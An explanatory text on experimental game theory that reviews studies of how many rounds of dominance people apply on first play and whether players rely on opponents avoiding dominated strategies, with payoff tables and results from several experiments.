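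Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, propose removing the circularity by changing what it means to believe something. Each player holds a ranked list of beliefs, compares strategies using the first, and turns to the next only to break a tie. Every strategy of the opponent appears somewhere on the list, so the player rules nothing out but considers some strategies infinitely less likely than others. In the game above, Row's first belief is that Column plays L, and the second is that Column plays R. T and B tie under the first belief and T does better under the second, so Row plays T. Column's first belief is that Row plays T, and the second is that Row plays B, so Column plays L. Both players now avoid weakly dominated strategies, and each thinks it infinitely more likely than not that the other does too.

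If the set of possible beliefs is rich enough, each further level of such reasoning corresponds to one more round of removing all of both players' weakly dominated strategies at once. This gives the number of rounds a precise meaning in games with ties. In the richest models, however, the levels cannot continue without end under mild conditions, although a finite game needs only finitely many.

Ranked beliefs probably do not describe how experimental subjects choose, because they break ties only for players who always respond to the smallest difference. Under the logit rule, an infinitely unlikely event adds nothing to the expected margin, so a player with Row's ranked beliefs who makes logit errors would choose B half of the time.

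Bicchieri and Schulte prove that, in finite games in which players forget nothing, common reasoning about weak dominance leads to the same strategies whether the players see a table or a tree. The subjects of Schotter and colleagues, however, chose the dominated l far more often from the table than when they moved second in the tree.

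## How many rounds of dominance people apply on first play

The first step in predicting how people will play an unfamiliar payoff table is to count the rounds of dominance each player needs. In the four-round game, Row needs four and Column needs three. When one round is enough, the equilibrium strategy is dominant, and about nine subjects in ten choose it. When a player needs two rounds, usually 60 to 80 per cent choose it. For three or more rounds, experiments have found anything from 11 to 90 per cent, so a forecast also requires knowing the payoffs to people who stop reasoning early.

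To measure how many rounds of dominance people apply on first play, experimenters give each subject many different games, once each, with changing partners, and withhold the results until the end. Subjects who play the same game repeatedly and see the results can drift to the equilibrium by copying successful choices, as they did in the two-person guessing game, so their later choices are poor evidence of reasoning. Using different games also helps identify the rule a subject follows, because several rules may lead to the same choice in one game but different choices in another.

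### Eighteen games with hidden payoffs

Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta used this method in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games* (2000; final version 2001) with students at the University of Arizona who had never studied game theory. In the main version of the experiment, 45 subjects played 18 games in which each player had two, three or four strategies. After the session, each subject drew one game at random and received 40 cents for every point earned in it.

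The payoffs were hidden in closed boxes on a computer screen. Subjects could click to open any box as often as they liked, but they had to close it before opening another and could not take notes. The software recorded which boxes they opened and in what order. Another 27 subjects played with all the boxes open. A third group received about 45 minutes of on-screen instruction in dominance and equilibrium, and the experimenters paid them for naming the equilibrium strategy, regardless of what anyone else chose. The results below use 12 subjects from this third group.

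| Rounds the player needs | Payoffs hidden | Payoffs visible | Taught game theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 63% | 69% | 96% |
| 3 (player has three strategies) | 11% | 22% | 88% |
| No single strategy dominates another (two strategies) | 50% | 52% | 92% |
| No single strategy dominates another (three strategies) | 18% | 28% | 92% |

The percentages are the shares of choices that matched the equilibrium. A subject choosing at random among three strategies would match it a third of the time, so the untrained subjects did worse than chance in the hardest games.

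| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 53,86 | 24,19 |
| **Middle** | 79,57 | 42,73 |
| **Bottom** | 28,23 | 71,50 |

Middle dominates Top. Once Top is eliminated, Right dominates Left, and against Right, Row earns 71 from Bottom and 42 from Middle. Row therefore needs three rounds of dominance to reach Bottom. But a Row player who averages the payoffs across the two columns gets 60.5 for Middle and 49.5 for Bottom, and so chooses Middle. A more careful player may guess that Column also goes by averages and will choose Left, but Middle is the best reply to Left too. Costa-Gomes and colleagues chose payoffs for which such shortcuts lead away from the equilibrium, so the mistakes all went in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

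Choosing Middle may not have been a mistake. Bottom pays more on average only if Column plays Right more than 64 per cent of the time, and in games of this kind about 65 per cent of the players in Column's position chose the equilibrium strategy. In another of the three-round games the threshold was 77 per cent, so the equilibrium strategy had the lower expected payoff. Costa-Gomes and colleagues calculated that always playing the equilibrium would have earned an expected $24.19 over all 18 games, compared with $24.93 for the best replies to what subjects actually did.

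The trained group shows that people can find the equilibrium in these tables, even with hidden payoffs. However, 17 of the 32 people recruited for it failed the test after the lesson, and those who passed no longer had to worry about what their partners would do. Because the training removed both ignorance of how to solve the games and doubt about partners, we can't tell from the comparison which mattered more for the untrained subjects.

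In the games in the table's last row, one of the player's three strategies is worse than a mixture of the other two. Subjects chose that strategy in 10 per cent of cases when payoffs were hidden and 4 per cent when they were visible, about as rarely as they chose strategies dominated by a single other strategy. In Alon and colleagues' random three-by-three games, by contrast, subjects were roughly twice as likely to choose a dominated strategy if only a mixture dominated it.

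The Arizona figures do not show that subjects spotted the mixture. A strategy that a mixture dominates never has the highest average payoff, so anyone who compares averages will avoid it without noticing the dominance. In all four games the dominated strategy also had the best worst case, so the low rates are mainly evidence that few subjects played for safety. When the mixture is only slightly better, as it may be in random tables, a slip or a taste for the safe option is enough to make people choose the dominated strategy.

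### What people choose when they stop early

Two families of rules describe players who reason for a few steps and then stop. In the level-k model, a level-1 player best-replies to an opponent assumed to choose at random, a level-2 player best-replies to level 1, a level-3 player to level 2, and so on. In the dominance family, a D1 player carries out one round of eliminating dominated strategies, assumes that the opponent picks at random among the remaining strategies, and best-replies to that. A D2 player does the same after two rounds.

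A level-k player respects k rounds of dominance, meaning that it never chooses a strategy those rounds would remove. A Dk player respects k + 1 rounds, because its final best reply adds a round. Level 2 and D1 therefore both respect two rounds and often make the same choices.

The next table applies both families to the four-round game, with the original payoffs and with two of them changed. In the second version, Row gets 4.5 instead of 4 at (T, L), and Column gets 3 instead of 4 at (B, L). The same four deletions solve both versions, and the equilibrium is still (M, C).

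| Type | Row, original | Column, original | Row, changed | Column, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | B | L or C | B | C |
| Level 2 | T or M | L | M | L |
| Level 3 | T | C | T | C |
| Level 4 | M | C | M | C |
| D1 | T or M | L or C | T | C |
| D2 | T or M | C | T | C |
| D3 | M | C | M | C |

With the original payoffs, many of the types are indifferent between two strategies, so the table is poorly suited to telling them apart. For example, a level-1 Column player gets an average of 2.33 from either L or C.

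After the change, level-1 Column players prefer C. A level-2 Row player expects C and chooses M, but a D1 Row player gives L and C equal weight and chooses T. M is Row's equilibrium strategy, so the level-2 player finds it in two steps, although the game takes Row four rounds to solve. The more sophisticated level-3 player does not choose M. An experimenter who measured depth of reasoning with this table alone would wrongly rank the level-2 player above the level-3 player.

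Costa-Gomes and colleagues estimated how common such types were, assuming that each subject kept to one rule in all 18 games but sometimes chose at random. From the choices of the 45 subjects with hidden payoffs, they estimated that about 50 per cent were level 2, 24 per cent were level 1 and 18 per cent were D1. About 4 per cent played the equilibrium, and another 4 per cent maximised the sum of both players' payoffs. The equilibrium rate fell so sharply because the common types all choose the equilibrium strategy in games that take a player one round, most of them also choose it in games that take two, and none of them does in the three-round games.

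The look-ups distinguish rules that lead to the same choices. A level-1 player needs only their own payoffs. A level-2 player has to add up the partner's payoffs to find the partner's level-1 choice, then check their own payoffs against that choice. A D1 player compares the partner's payoffs pair by pair to see whether one strategy dominates another.

When Costa-Gomes and colleagues added the look-ups to the estimation, level 1 and level 2 each came to about 45 per cent, and D1 disappeared. Subjects whose choices looked like D1 had not searched the table the way D1 requires. Trained subjects opened more boxes and compared payoffs up and down the columns far more often than untrained subjects. So most untrained subjects who respected two rounds of dominance probably guessed what the partner would like and replied to that, without ever looking for a dominated strategy. The estimate rests on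 assumptions about how thinking guides the search, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues admit are untestable.

### A forecast for the four-round game

The estimated types can be used to forecast choices in a matrix game that nobody has played. The forecast adds up each type's predicted choices, allowing for its errors and weighting it by its frequency.

Take the level-2 Row players in the original four-round game, who are indifferent between T and M. Level-2 subjects in Arizona chose at random about 20 per cent of the time. If those who are indifferent split evenly, 47 per cent of level-2 Row players will choose T, 47 per cent M, and 7 per cent B. The same calculation for the other types, with their own error rates, gives this forecast:

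| Row | | Column | |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 33% | L | 61% |
| M (equilibrium) | 36% | C (equilibrium) | 25% |
| B | 31% | R | 14% |

Row's choices would look almost random. Column would mostly choose L, which level-2 players pick because they expect Row to choose B. Only about 9 per cent of pairs would reach (M, C). A Row player who knew this forecast would choose T, which has an expected payoff of 2.69 against 2.34 for M.

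These numbers depend on 45 students at one university, and the estimate for D1 is especially uncertain because the D1 subjects apparently chose at random 70 per cent of the time. But an experimenter can write down such a forecast before collecting data, and then compare a low rate of equilibrium play with the forecast instead of treating it as a puzzle.

### Games in which the equilibrium predicts well

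The forecast could also be badly wrong, since some subjects do much better in games that look just as hard. Rey-Biel (2005), in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, had 80 University College London students with no background in economics or game theory play ten three-by-three games, again once each and without feedback. The two payoffs in every cell added up to £12, so whatever one player gained the other lost.

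Subjects chose the equilibrium strategy in 80 per cent of all cases. The table sorts the choices by the number of rounds of dominance each player needs to find it. Rey-Biel's list assigns the larger number of rounds to the wrong player in four of the ten games, so the figures here use a new count based on the payoffs.

| Rounds the player needs | Chose the equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
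| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 78% |
| Not dominance-solvable | 73% |

Rey-Biel reports no clear relation between the number of rounds and equilibrium play. In the recount, equilibrium play declines steadily as rounds are added, but the gap between one round and four is small enough to be chance and much smaller than the sharp drop in Arizona. The equilibrium also predicted choices better than level 1, level 2, level 3 or D1. Where it disagreed with D1, it was right 78 per cent of the time and D1 was right 49 per cent.

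The constant sum may explain much of this. In a constant-sum game that has an equilibrium without randomising, a player can find their equilibrium strategy by choosing the one whose lowest payoff is highest. In one of Rey-Biel's four-round games, the lowest payoffs of Row's strategies are 1, 4 and 7, and those of Column's are 5, 1 and 2. The equilibrium strategies are the ones with 7 and 5. A cautious subject who looks only at their own payoffs can therefore appear to have done four rounds of elimination. In the Arizona game above, the same rule selects Middle.

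The share of subjects who took this route is uncertain. In Arizona, hardly anyone fitted the cautious type. But Rey-Biel also ran the games with one player moving first and the other seeing the move, and asked subjects to explain their choices. About 65 per cent of the first movers described working out the other player's reply, while 23 per cent described looking for the action whose lowest payoff was highest. First movers have an easier problem, however, so their explanations may not apply to players who choose at the same time.

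Constant-sum games also don't allow both players to earn more at once, so a subject who wants everyone to do well has no reason to leave the equilibrium. A preference for equal shares could still matter. To test for it, Rey-Biel included a cell paying £6 each in half of the sessions and replaced it with a £7 and £5 split in the rest. This made no difference to choices, although it changed each player's payoff in that cell by only £1.

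Rey-Biel suggests two further causes of the high rate of equilibrium play. The payoffs were mostly single digits, paid in pounds without conversion, which makes them easier to compare. Subjects also stated beliefs about how many of ten opponents would choose each strategy, which may be more natural than stating a probability. But the belief questions cannot explain the high rate, because subjects in half the sessions made all their choices before hearing about these questions, and they chose in the same way as the others.

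Subjects underestimated how often their opponents would choose the equilibrium strategy. On average they expected 58 per cent to choose it, when 80 per cent did. In the Arizona games such doubt would often have been a reason to choose another strategy. But in Rey-Biel's games the equilibrium strategy was usually still the best reply, and 73 per cent of choices were best replies to subjects' stated beliefs.

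Other experiments with three-by-three games fall in between. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, Stahl and Wilson found 68 per cent equilibrium play in symmetric games with round-number payoffs that take three rounds of dominance to solve. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found only 35 per cent in an experiment that Rey-Biel describes as very similar to the London one, except that the payoffs were not constant-sum and had more digits, and subjects were asked about probabilities. Because these studies differ in several ways, we can't tell from them which difference mattered most.

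In the random games that Alon and colleagues analysed, nobody chose the payoffs to make the equilibrium easy or hard to find. Equilibrium play still dropped at three rounds, and it was also significantly lower in games with a single equilibrium that dominance does not reach. Payoffs chosen to mislead therefore don't fully explain the decline in Arizona, though they probably explain its size. In a random table, the strategy with the highest average payoff is sometimes also the equilibrium strategy, so people who stop early sometimes play the equilibrium by accident.

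Alon and colleagues also found that 86 symmetric three-by-three games from six laboratory experiments were dominance-solvable much less often than random games. These experiments may therefore overstate how often people would miss the equilibrium in games that nobody had selected.

### Measuring depth without assuming a starting point

In all these tables, the number of rounds a subject seems to apply depends on what the analyst assumes about the last step of the subject's reasoning. Level k and the D types both end with a guess that the other player chooses at random. If a subject makes a different guess, the analyst may credit them with too many rounds or too few.

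*Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) avoids this with games in which the players sit in a ring. Each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the next player's. With four players, player 4 has a dominant strategy. Player 3 should reply to it, player 2 to player 3's reply, and player 1 to player 2's. The experimenter then changes only player 4's payoffs, which makes a different strategy dominant.

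A subject in player 3's seat has the same payoffs as before, so if they now choose differently, they must have taken player 4's payoffs into account. A subject in player 2's seat who switches has reasoned through two other players. This assumes that people who do not reason that far will ignore the change, because it concerns payoffs they never consider. They can make any guess about the others, so long as the guess stays the same.

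Kneeland's estimates were as follows.

| What the subject does | Share of subjects |
|---|---|
| Is rational | 93% |
| Also believes that others are rational | 71% |
| Also believes that others believe this | 44% |
| Goes at least one step further | 22% |

The method does not distinguish level 2 from D1, because both would respond to a change one seat away and ignore a change two seats away. The depth estimate is the same for either.

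The first two shares are close to the Arizona results for one and two rounds. The third is much higher than the 11 to 22 per cent who chose the equilibrium strategy in the three-round games there. This is partly because a ring lays out the chain of reasoning one player at a time, whereas an ordinary table makes the subject switch between two sets of payoffs in the same cells. Kneeland's 44 per cent therefore shouldn't be used unadjusted to forecast play in a two-player table.

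Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, warn that the choice of game can distort the measured depth enough to make it invalid. They propose a modified ring game, the e-ring game, and compare the same people across games to find out how much of the measured depth depends on the person. The same caution applies to Rosemarie Nagel's number-guessing contest, the best-known many-player case.

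### Ninety thousand first choices

Recent studies use thousands of games, where earlier ones used a dozen or so made by hand. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues generated 2,416 two-by-two games and collected 93,460 first choices from 4,900 people recruited through Prolific. Each person played about 20 games, with new partners and no feedback.

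They scored each theory on a scale from 0, for guessing at random, to 100, for the accuracy of a neural network trained on the same choices. Nash equilibrium scored 24. Level 1 with logit errors and some aversion to risk scored 82. Equilibrium scored low partly because, in a game whose only equilibrium involves no randomising, it predicts that everyone will choose the same strategy, and it loses points even when 85 per cent do.

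To find out what the simple model missed, Zhu and colleagues let a neural network set the model's parameters separately for each game. A version that kept everyone at level 2 and let only the amount of error vary by game scored 96. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well raised the score to 97. Errors in a player's own reply mattered more than the errors the player expected from the opponent. In these games, then, people's play differs from game to game mainly in how reliably they pick the better strategy, and much less in how many steps of reasoning they take.

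Two-by-two games can't show how people handle long chains of dominance, because strict dominance solves these games in at most two rounds. But Zhu and colleagues used them to search for features that make choices noisier, and combined those features into an index of complexity. The features include the number of reasoning steps needed to reach the equilibrium, how hard it is to weigh a strategy's gains in one column against its losses in another, the size and spread of the payoffs, and the inequality between the two players' payoffs.

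People took longer over games that scored higher on this index, and in a second experiment with 500 new games they were also less sure of having chosen well. Both correlations were below 0.25, so the index explains little of the variation in response time or confidence. It is more clearly useful for forecasting. In complex games, choices respond less to the difference in expected payoff between the strategies, so the λ in the logit rule should be lower. A forecast that uses the λ from easy games will overestimate how many people choose the better strategy in hard ones.

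*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) uses an even larger collection of 119,147 choices by 78,657 people, mostly students, in classroom games such as dividing a sum of money or setting a firm's output. Each person chose at most once in each game, and only 1,734 played five or more games. Costa-Gomes and colleagues needed 18 games to assign a rule to most of their subjects. Large samples of single choices can be used to predict how a group will play a matrix game, but estimating how many rounds of dominance a given person applies requires many games per person.

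## Whether a player will rely on the other player avoiding a dominated strategy

A subject who applies one round of dominance but not a second may have missed the second step, or may have seen it and decided not to rely on the other player avoiding a dominated strategy. The smallest game in which this can happen has two strategies for each player. Row can choose L or R. L gives Row the same payoff whatever Column does, while R gives Row more than L if Column chooses r and less if Column chooses l. If Row chooses R, Column earns more from r than from l. Two rounds of dominance lead to (R, r), as in the earlier game where L gives both players 4.

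A Row player who chooses L may have made a mistake, for instance by never looking at Column's payoffs. Row may instead have seen that l is dominated but doubted that Column would avoid it. Row may care about something besides money, such as what Column earns. Or the display may be responsible, if Row chooses R when the payoffs are shown in a tree diagram but L when the same payoffs are shown in a table. These causes all lead to the same choice, so an experimenter has to change one thing at a time to tell them apart.

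### Seven versions of one bet

Beard and Beil (1994), in *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?*, let Row move first and Column respond after seeing Row's choice. In their baseline version, if Row chose L, Row got $9.75 and Column got $3. If Row chose R, Column could choose r, which gave Row $10 and Column $5, or l, which gave Row $3 and Column $4.75.

Let p be the probability that Column chooses r. R has the higher expected payoff for Row if

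10p + 3(1 − p) > 9.75, which means p > (9.75 − 3)/(10 − 3) = 96.4%

Row risks $6.75 to gain 25 cents, so Row has to be almost certain that Column will avoid the dominated strategy. The other six versions change some of the payoffs. The table gives the results as Wang lists them, with Row's payoff first in each pair.

| Version | L | R, then l | R, then r | Threshold | Row chose L | Column chose r after R | Pairs |
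|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 9.75, 3 | 3, 4.75 | 10, 5 | 96% | 66% | 83% | 35 |
| 2. Lower safe payoff | 9, 3 | 3, 4.75 | 10, 5 | 86% | 65% | 100% | 31 |
| 3. Much lower safe payoff | 7, 3 | 3, 4.75 | 10, 5 | 57% | 20% | 100% | 25 |
| 4. Column loses more from l | 9.75, 3 | 3, 3 | 10, 5 | 96% | 47% | 100% | 32 |
| 5. Column prefers L | 9.75, 6 | 3, 4.75 | 10, 5 | 96% | 86% | 100% | 21 |
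| 6. R doubles Column's payoff | 9.75, 5 | 5, 9.75 | 10, 10 | 95% | 31% | 100% | 26 |
| 7. All payoffs times six | 58.5, 18 | 18, 28.5 | 60, 30 | 96% | 67% | 100% | 30 |

The percentages imply that 91 of the 200 Row players chose R and that 89 of the 91 Column players who then moved chose r. At that rate R is worth about $9.85 to Row. This is only 10 cents more than L in the baseline, so choosing L there was at most a small mistake. Against the baseline's own Column players it was not a mistake, because 2 of the 12 who moved chose l. But R is worth 85 cents more than L in version 2, where two-thirds of Row players still chose L, and $2.85 more in version 3, where a fifth did.

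If Row players cared only about their expected earnings, those choosing L would be the ones whose confidence in Column fell below the threshold. On that assumption, 20 per cent of Row players were less than 57 per cent sure that Column would avoid the dominated strategy, another 45 per cent were between 57 and 86 per cent sure, and about a third were more than 96 per cent sure. Ordinary risk aversion raises the thresholds only slightly. For a player whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payoff, they become 64, 89 and 97 per cent.

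Version 4 tests most directly whether Row players doubt that Column will avoid the dominated strategy. Row's payoffs are the same as in the baseline, but choosing l now costs Column $2 instead of 25 cents. The share of Row players choosing L fell from 66 to 47 per cent, as expected if some of them were worried that Column might choose l. But with so few pairs, a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in eight.

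Versions 5 and 6 bring in other motives. In version 5, L gives Column $6, so Row's choice of R costs Column at least $1. Eighty-six per cent of Row players chose L. They may have feared that Column would retaliate, or they may not have wanted to take a dollar from someone else to gain 25 cents. Both motives favour L, so this version can't distinguish between them. In the baseline, R always gives Column more than L does, so generosity is a reason to choose R and can't explain the safe choices there.

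In version 6, the threshold and Column's loss from choosing l are almost the same as in the baseline, but Column gets $10 instead of $5 when R is followed by r. The share of Row players choosing L fell to 31 per cent, a drop that would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Some Row players probably wanted to help Column, or expected Column to return the favour. Row's worst possible payoff from R was also higher, $5 instead of $3, which may have encouraged them to choose it.

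Larger stakes made no difference in version 7. But the expected stakes may not have risen, because Wang labels this version "1/6 payoff", which suggests the experimenters paid out only one time in six.

A fixed mixture of level-k types does not account for these results either. A player who expects Column to choose at random would pick L in all seven versions, and one who expects Column to choose r would pick R in all seven. The share choosing L would then be about the same in every version, but it ranged from 20 to 86 per cent.

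### When the other player's mistake costs two cents

Goeree and Holt did the opposite of version 4 and reduced how much Column loses by choosing l. Payoffs in the table are in cents, and the figures again come from Wang's slides.

| Version | L | R, then l | R, then r | Threshold | Row chose L | Column chose r after R | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. l costs Column 40 | 70, 60 | 60, 10 | 90, 50 | 33% | 12% | 100% | 25 |
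| A. l costs Column 2 | 70, 60 | 60, 48 | 90, 50 | 33% | 32% | 53% | 25 |
| B. l costs Column 60 | 80, 50 | 20, 10 | 90, 70 | 86% | 13% | 100% | 15 |
| B. l costs Column 2 | 80, 50 | 20, 68 | 90, 70 | 86% | 52% | 75% | 25 |
| B. As above, other payoffs times five | 400, 250 | 100, 348 | 450, 350 | 86% | 80% | 80% | 25 |

Row players were often right to doubt that Column would avoid the dominated strategy. In the B game where l costs 2 cents, three of the 12 Column players who moved chose l, so R earned Row about 72 cents on average, while L paid 80. The 52 per cent of Row players who chose L therefore did better than the rest. In the corresponding A game, eight of 17 Column players chose l, but Row lost only 10 cents when this happened. R earned about 76 cents on average and L paid 70, so the third of Row players who chose L gave up about 6 cents on average.

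The two games also differ in why Column might choose l. In the A game, R leaves Column at least 10 cents worse off than L, and Column may be willing to pay 2 cents to punish Row for it. In the B game, R gives Column more than L, so resentment cannot explain l. Goeree and Holt point to this difference when they discuss why threats worked better in games where R hurts Column.

Pooling both sets of experiments shows how much Column's reliability depends on the margin between r and l.

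| Column's loss from choosing l | Column players who chose l |
|---|---|
| 2 cents | 12 of 34 |
| 25 cents | 2 of 64 |
| 40 cents or more | 0 of 62 |

The experiments differ in many ways besides this loss, but the pattern is what the logit rule predicts. Whether Row should rely on Column therefore depends on both players' payoffs. Row's payoffs set the threshold, and Column's payoffs largely determine whether Column's behaviour meets it. An experimenter who reports only that "l is dominated" leaves out Column's payoffs.

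### The same payoffs as a table and as a tree

In all these games, Column sees Row's move. Schotter and colleagues compared three ways of playing a game with the same payoffs. L gives both players 4, R followed by l gives Row 0 and Column 1, and R followed by r gives Row 6 and Column 3. In the first version, subjects saw a table and chose at the same time. In the second, they saw a tree and moved in turn. In the third, they saw the tree but chose at the same time, so Column did not know whether Row had chosen R.

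| Format | Row chose R | Column chose r | Average payoff to Row from R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, simultaneous choices | 43% | 80% | 4.80 |
| Tree, simultaneous choices | 86% | 88% | 5.28 |
| Tree, choices in turn | 92% | 98% | 5.88 |

The last column of the table multiplies 6 by the share of Column players who chose r. R had the higher expected payoff, 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 against 4 from L, yet 57 per cent of Row players chose L. Choosing L made sense only if they expected fewer than two-thirds of Column players to choose r.

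Drawing the tree doubled the share of Row players choosing R, although it added no information and hardly changed what Column players did. Letting Column see Row's move then raised the share by only another six percentage points. So most of the difference between the table and the game played in turn comes from drawing the tree. The tree puts Column's decision after R, where Row can see that Column loses 2 points by choosing l. In the table, Row has to find this by comparing Column's payoffs across two cells and ignoring the row in which they tie. The experiment does not show whether the tree helped Row players notice Column's loss or made them more confident that Column players would notice it.

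The same researchers also tried a three-by-three game, which has less room for such an effect.

| | m | b | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 4,4 | 4,4 | 4,4 |
| **M** | 6,3 | 0,0 | 0,1 |
| **B** | 0,0 | 3,6 | 0,1 |

For Row, T strictly dominates B. Once Row drops B, m weakly dominates both t and b for Column, and once Column plays m, Row prefers M. Three rounds of elimination therefore lead to (M, m). But 82 per cent of Row players chose T, 16 per cent chose M and 2 per cent chose B, while 70 per cent of Column players chose t, 26 per cent chose m and 4 per cent chose b.

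Row players who stayed with T were right. M pays 6 only if Column chooses m, so it beats T only if the probability of m is above two-thirds. Column players chose m 26 per cent of the time, so M was worth 1.56 points on average, against 4 from T. Column players also had little reason to change. Given what Row players did, m earned about 3.76 and t about 3.46, a small difference because the two tie whenever Row chooses T. Hardly anyone failed the first round of elimination. The low rate of M is weak evidence of whether Row players could take the third, because most Column players had not taken the second.

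When subjects played a sequential version, in which Column saw whether Row had turned down the 4 points, the share choosing T fell only to 70 per cent. A Column player could have reasoned that a Row player who gave up 4 must be aiming for 6, and so chosen m. Game theorists call this forward induction. But of the Column players who reached the choice between m and b, 69 per cent chose b, the strategy that could give them 6. Schotter and colleagues were surprised that the way a game was presented mattered most in the simplest games, where subjects should be least likely to be misled by it.

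Other experiments have found display effects less consistently. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Brandts and Charness of 29 comparisons between subjects who responded move by move and subjects who stated a plan in advance. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine gave mixed results.

Their own experiment tests an explanation based on the number of options. In a centipede game, two players alternate turns, and on each turn a player either takes the larger share of a growing sum, which ends the game, or passes. A player with two turns who chooses at random at each one takes the money at the first turn half the time, but a player who chooses at random among three plans (take at the first turn, take at the second, never take) does so only a third of the time. Players who expect their opponents to choose at random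 should therefore expect more passing when everyone chooses among plans, and should pass for longer themselves.

Hu and colleagues found that subjects stopped later with such plans, and the difference was in the predicted direction in all six of their games. They also had subjects state what they would do at every turn, including turns that their own earlier choices ruled out. Two of the four possible plans then involve taking at the first turn, so the explanation predicts the same behaviour as in move-by-move play. They found no significant difference between the two in five of the six games.

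This explanation does not account for Schotter's result, a 43-point difference between the table and the tree, because Row and Column each have two options in both. Still, before blaming the display for a difference, a designer can check whether the two versions offer the same number of choices.

Hu and colleagues also discuss a study by Kawagoe and Takizawa that found no difference between the two methods. In that study, the same subjects played the same game by one method immediately after the other, so they may have repeated their earlier choices. A comparison of displays is more reliable with different subjects in each version, or with several games in random order.

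### Replacing the other player with a program

In *Cognitive ability and the effect of strategic uncertainty*, Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2016) report an experiment in Paris that removed Row's uncertainty about Column's choice in half of the treatments. In those treatments, a computer program played Column, and the instructions stated in bold type that it would choose r in every round. In the other treatments, Column was another subject.

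Each subject played only one of four payoff tables, for ten rounds, with a new partner in each round when partners were human. The experimenters paid for one round, chosen at random. The first table had the payoffs of Beard and Beil's baseline, in euros. The second lowered Row's safe payoff to 8.50 and raised Row's payoff at (R, l) to 6.50, which cut the threshold to 57 per cent. The third and fourth tables kept Row's payoffs from the first and second, respectively, but raised Column's loss from choosing l from 0.25 to 1.50.

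| Payoff table | Threshold | Human Columns who chose r | Row chose R, human partner | Row chose R, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. High threshold, Column loses 0.25 | 96% | 81% | 49% | 77% |
| 2. Low threshold, Column loses 0.25 | 57% | 81% | 73% | 77% |
| 3. High threshold, Column loses 1.50 | 96% | 92% | 45% | 69% |
| 4. Low threshold, Column loses 1.50 | 57% | 94% | 74% or 77% | 87% |

(Hanaki and colleagues give both figures for human partners in the fourth table.)

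The program raised the share choosing R by 28 points in the first table and 24 in the third. The rise was between 4 and 13 points in the second and fourth, and was not statistically significant in the second. One would expect these differences if subjects sensibly doubted human partners. In the first and third tables, human partners did not reach the 96 per cent threshold, so L had the higher expected payoff and doubt was justified. In the second and fourth, they easily exceeded the 57 per cent threshold, so doubt should not have stopped anyone from choosing R.

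Doubt about the partner does not explain all the safe choices, though. Between 13 and 31 per cent of choices were still L when the partner was a program. In the first and third tables, Row earned only 0.25 less by choosing L, so inattentive subjects had little incentive to choose more carefully. But in the second table Row earned 1.50 less, and 23 per cent of choices were still L. Apparently, most of the safe choices made with human partners in that table would have happened even without such doubt.

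Human Column players chose r more often when they stood to lose more, but Row players paired with them chose R about equally often whether Column stood to lose 0.25 or 1.50. This conflicts with version 4 of Beard and Beil and with Goeree and Holt's results. One possible reason is that fewer of the Paris subjects looked at Column's payoffs, because they chose simultaneously from a table while the American subjects moved in turn. Hanaki and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Polonio, Di Guida and Coricelli in which some subjects never looked at the other player's payoffs.

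In the sessions with the second and third tables, the experimenters also gave subjects 16 questions from Raven's test, which measures the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems by having people complete patterns of pictures. With human partners, the scores had no relation to how often a subject chose R. With the program, higher scorers chose R more often, with a correlation of 0.57 in the second table (p < 0.001) and 0.27 in the third (p = 0.09).

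| Score on Raven's test | Average choices of R in ten rounds, human partner | Average choices of R in ten rounds, program |
|---|---|---|
| Low (below 7) | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| High (above 10) | 5.8 | 8.8 |

High scorers thus chose L often with people and seldom with the program, which suggests that doubt about people explains most of their safe choices. Low scorers chose L almost as often with the program as with people, so their safe choices had another cause. If all partners had been human, the two groups would have looked alike. The difference between the groups is borderline significant (p = 0.051), and the experimenters pooled data from the two payoff tables to get enough subjects.

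Replacing Column with a program removes more than Row's doubt. Nobody receives the program's payoff, so Row also has no reason to be generous or to fear resentment. Generosity favours R in the first table, so the 28-point gap may understate the effect of doubt. An experimenter who wants to remove only doubt can let the program choose for Column and pay Column's earnings to a real person who makes no decision.

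### Telling players what the other one wants

Even a Row player who trusts Column to reason well may not know Column's preferences. The table shows payoffs in money, but some people prefer an equal split to a slightly larger payoff for themselves, so a strategy that is dominated in money may not be dominated for them. Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2017), in *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?*, tested how much this matters with 164 subjects at the University of Heidelberg.

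Each subject first ranked eight pairs of payments to themselves and another person. The subjects then played four two-by-two games built from those pairs, once each, against different opponents and without feedback. In one treatment they saw only their own ranking of a game's four outcomes. In the other they also saw the opponent's ranking, shown as one to four stars for each outcome.

This is the third of the four games, with payments in euros.

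| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4,4 | 8,3 |
| **D** | 3,3 | 7,7 |

For a Row player who cares only about money, U strictly dominates D, and Column should reply with L. But a Row player who prefers (7, 7) to (8, 3) would choose D if expecting R, so U no longer dominates. According to the published rankings, U was strictly dominant for 59 of the 82 subjects in Row's position, or 72 per cent. A Column player who cares only about money needs to be 80 per cent sure that Row will play U before L pays more than R, so one who did not know the opponent's ranking had good reason to hesitate.

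Brunner and colleagues looked at the 147 decisions in which the subject's only equilibrium strategy was not dominant but the opponent had a dominant strategy. They estimate that subjects chose the equilibrium strategy about 29 per cent of the time when they could not see the opponent's ranking and about 51 per cent when they could. The difference is highly significant overall, but when the four games were tested separately it was significant only in the third.

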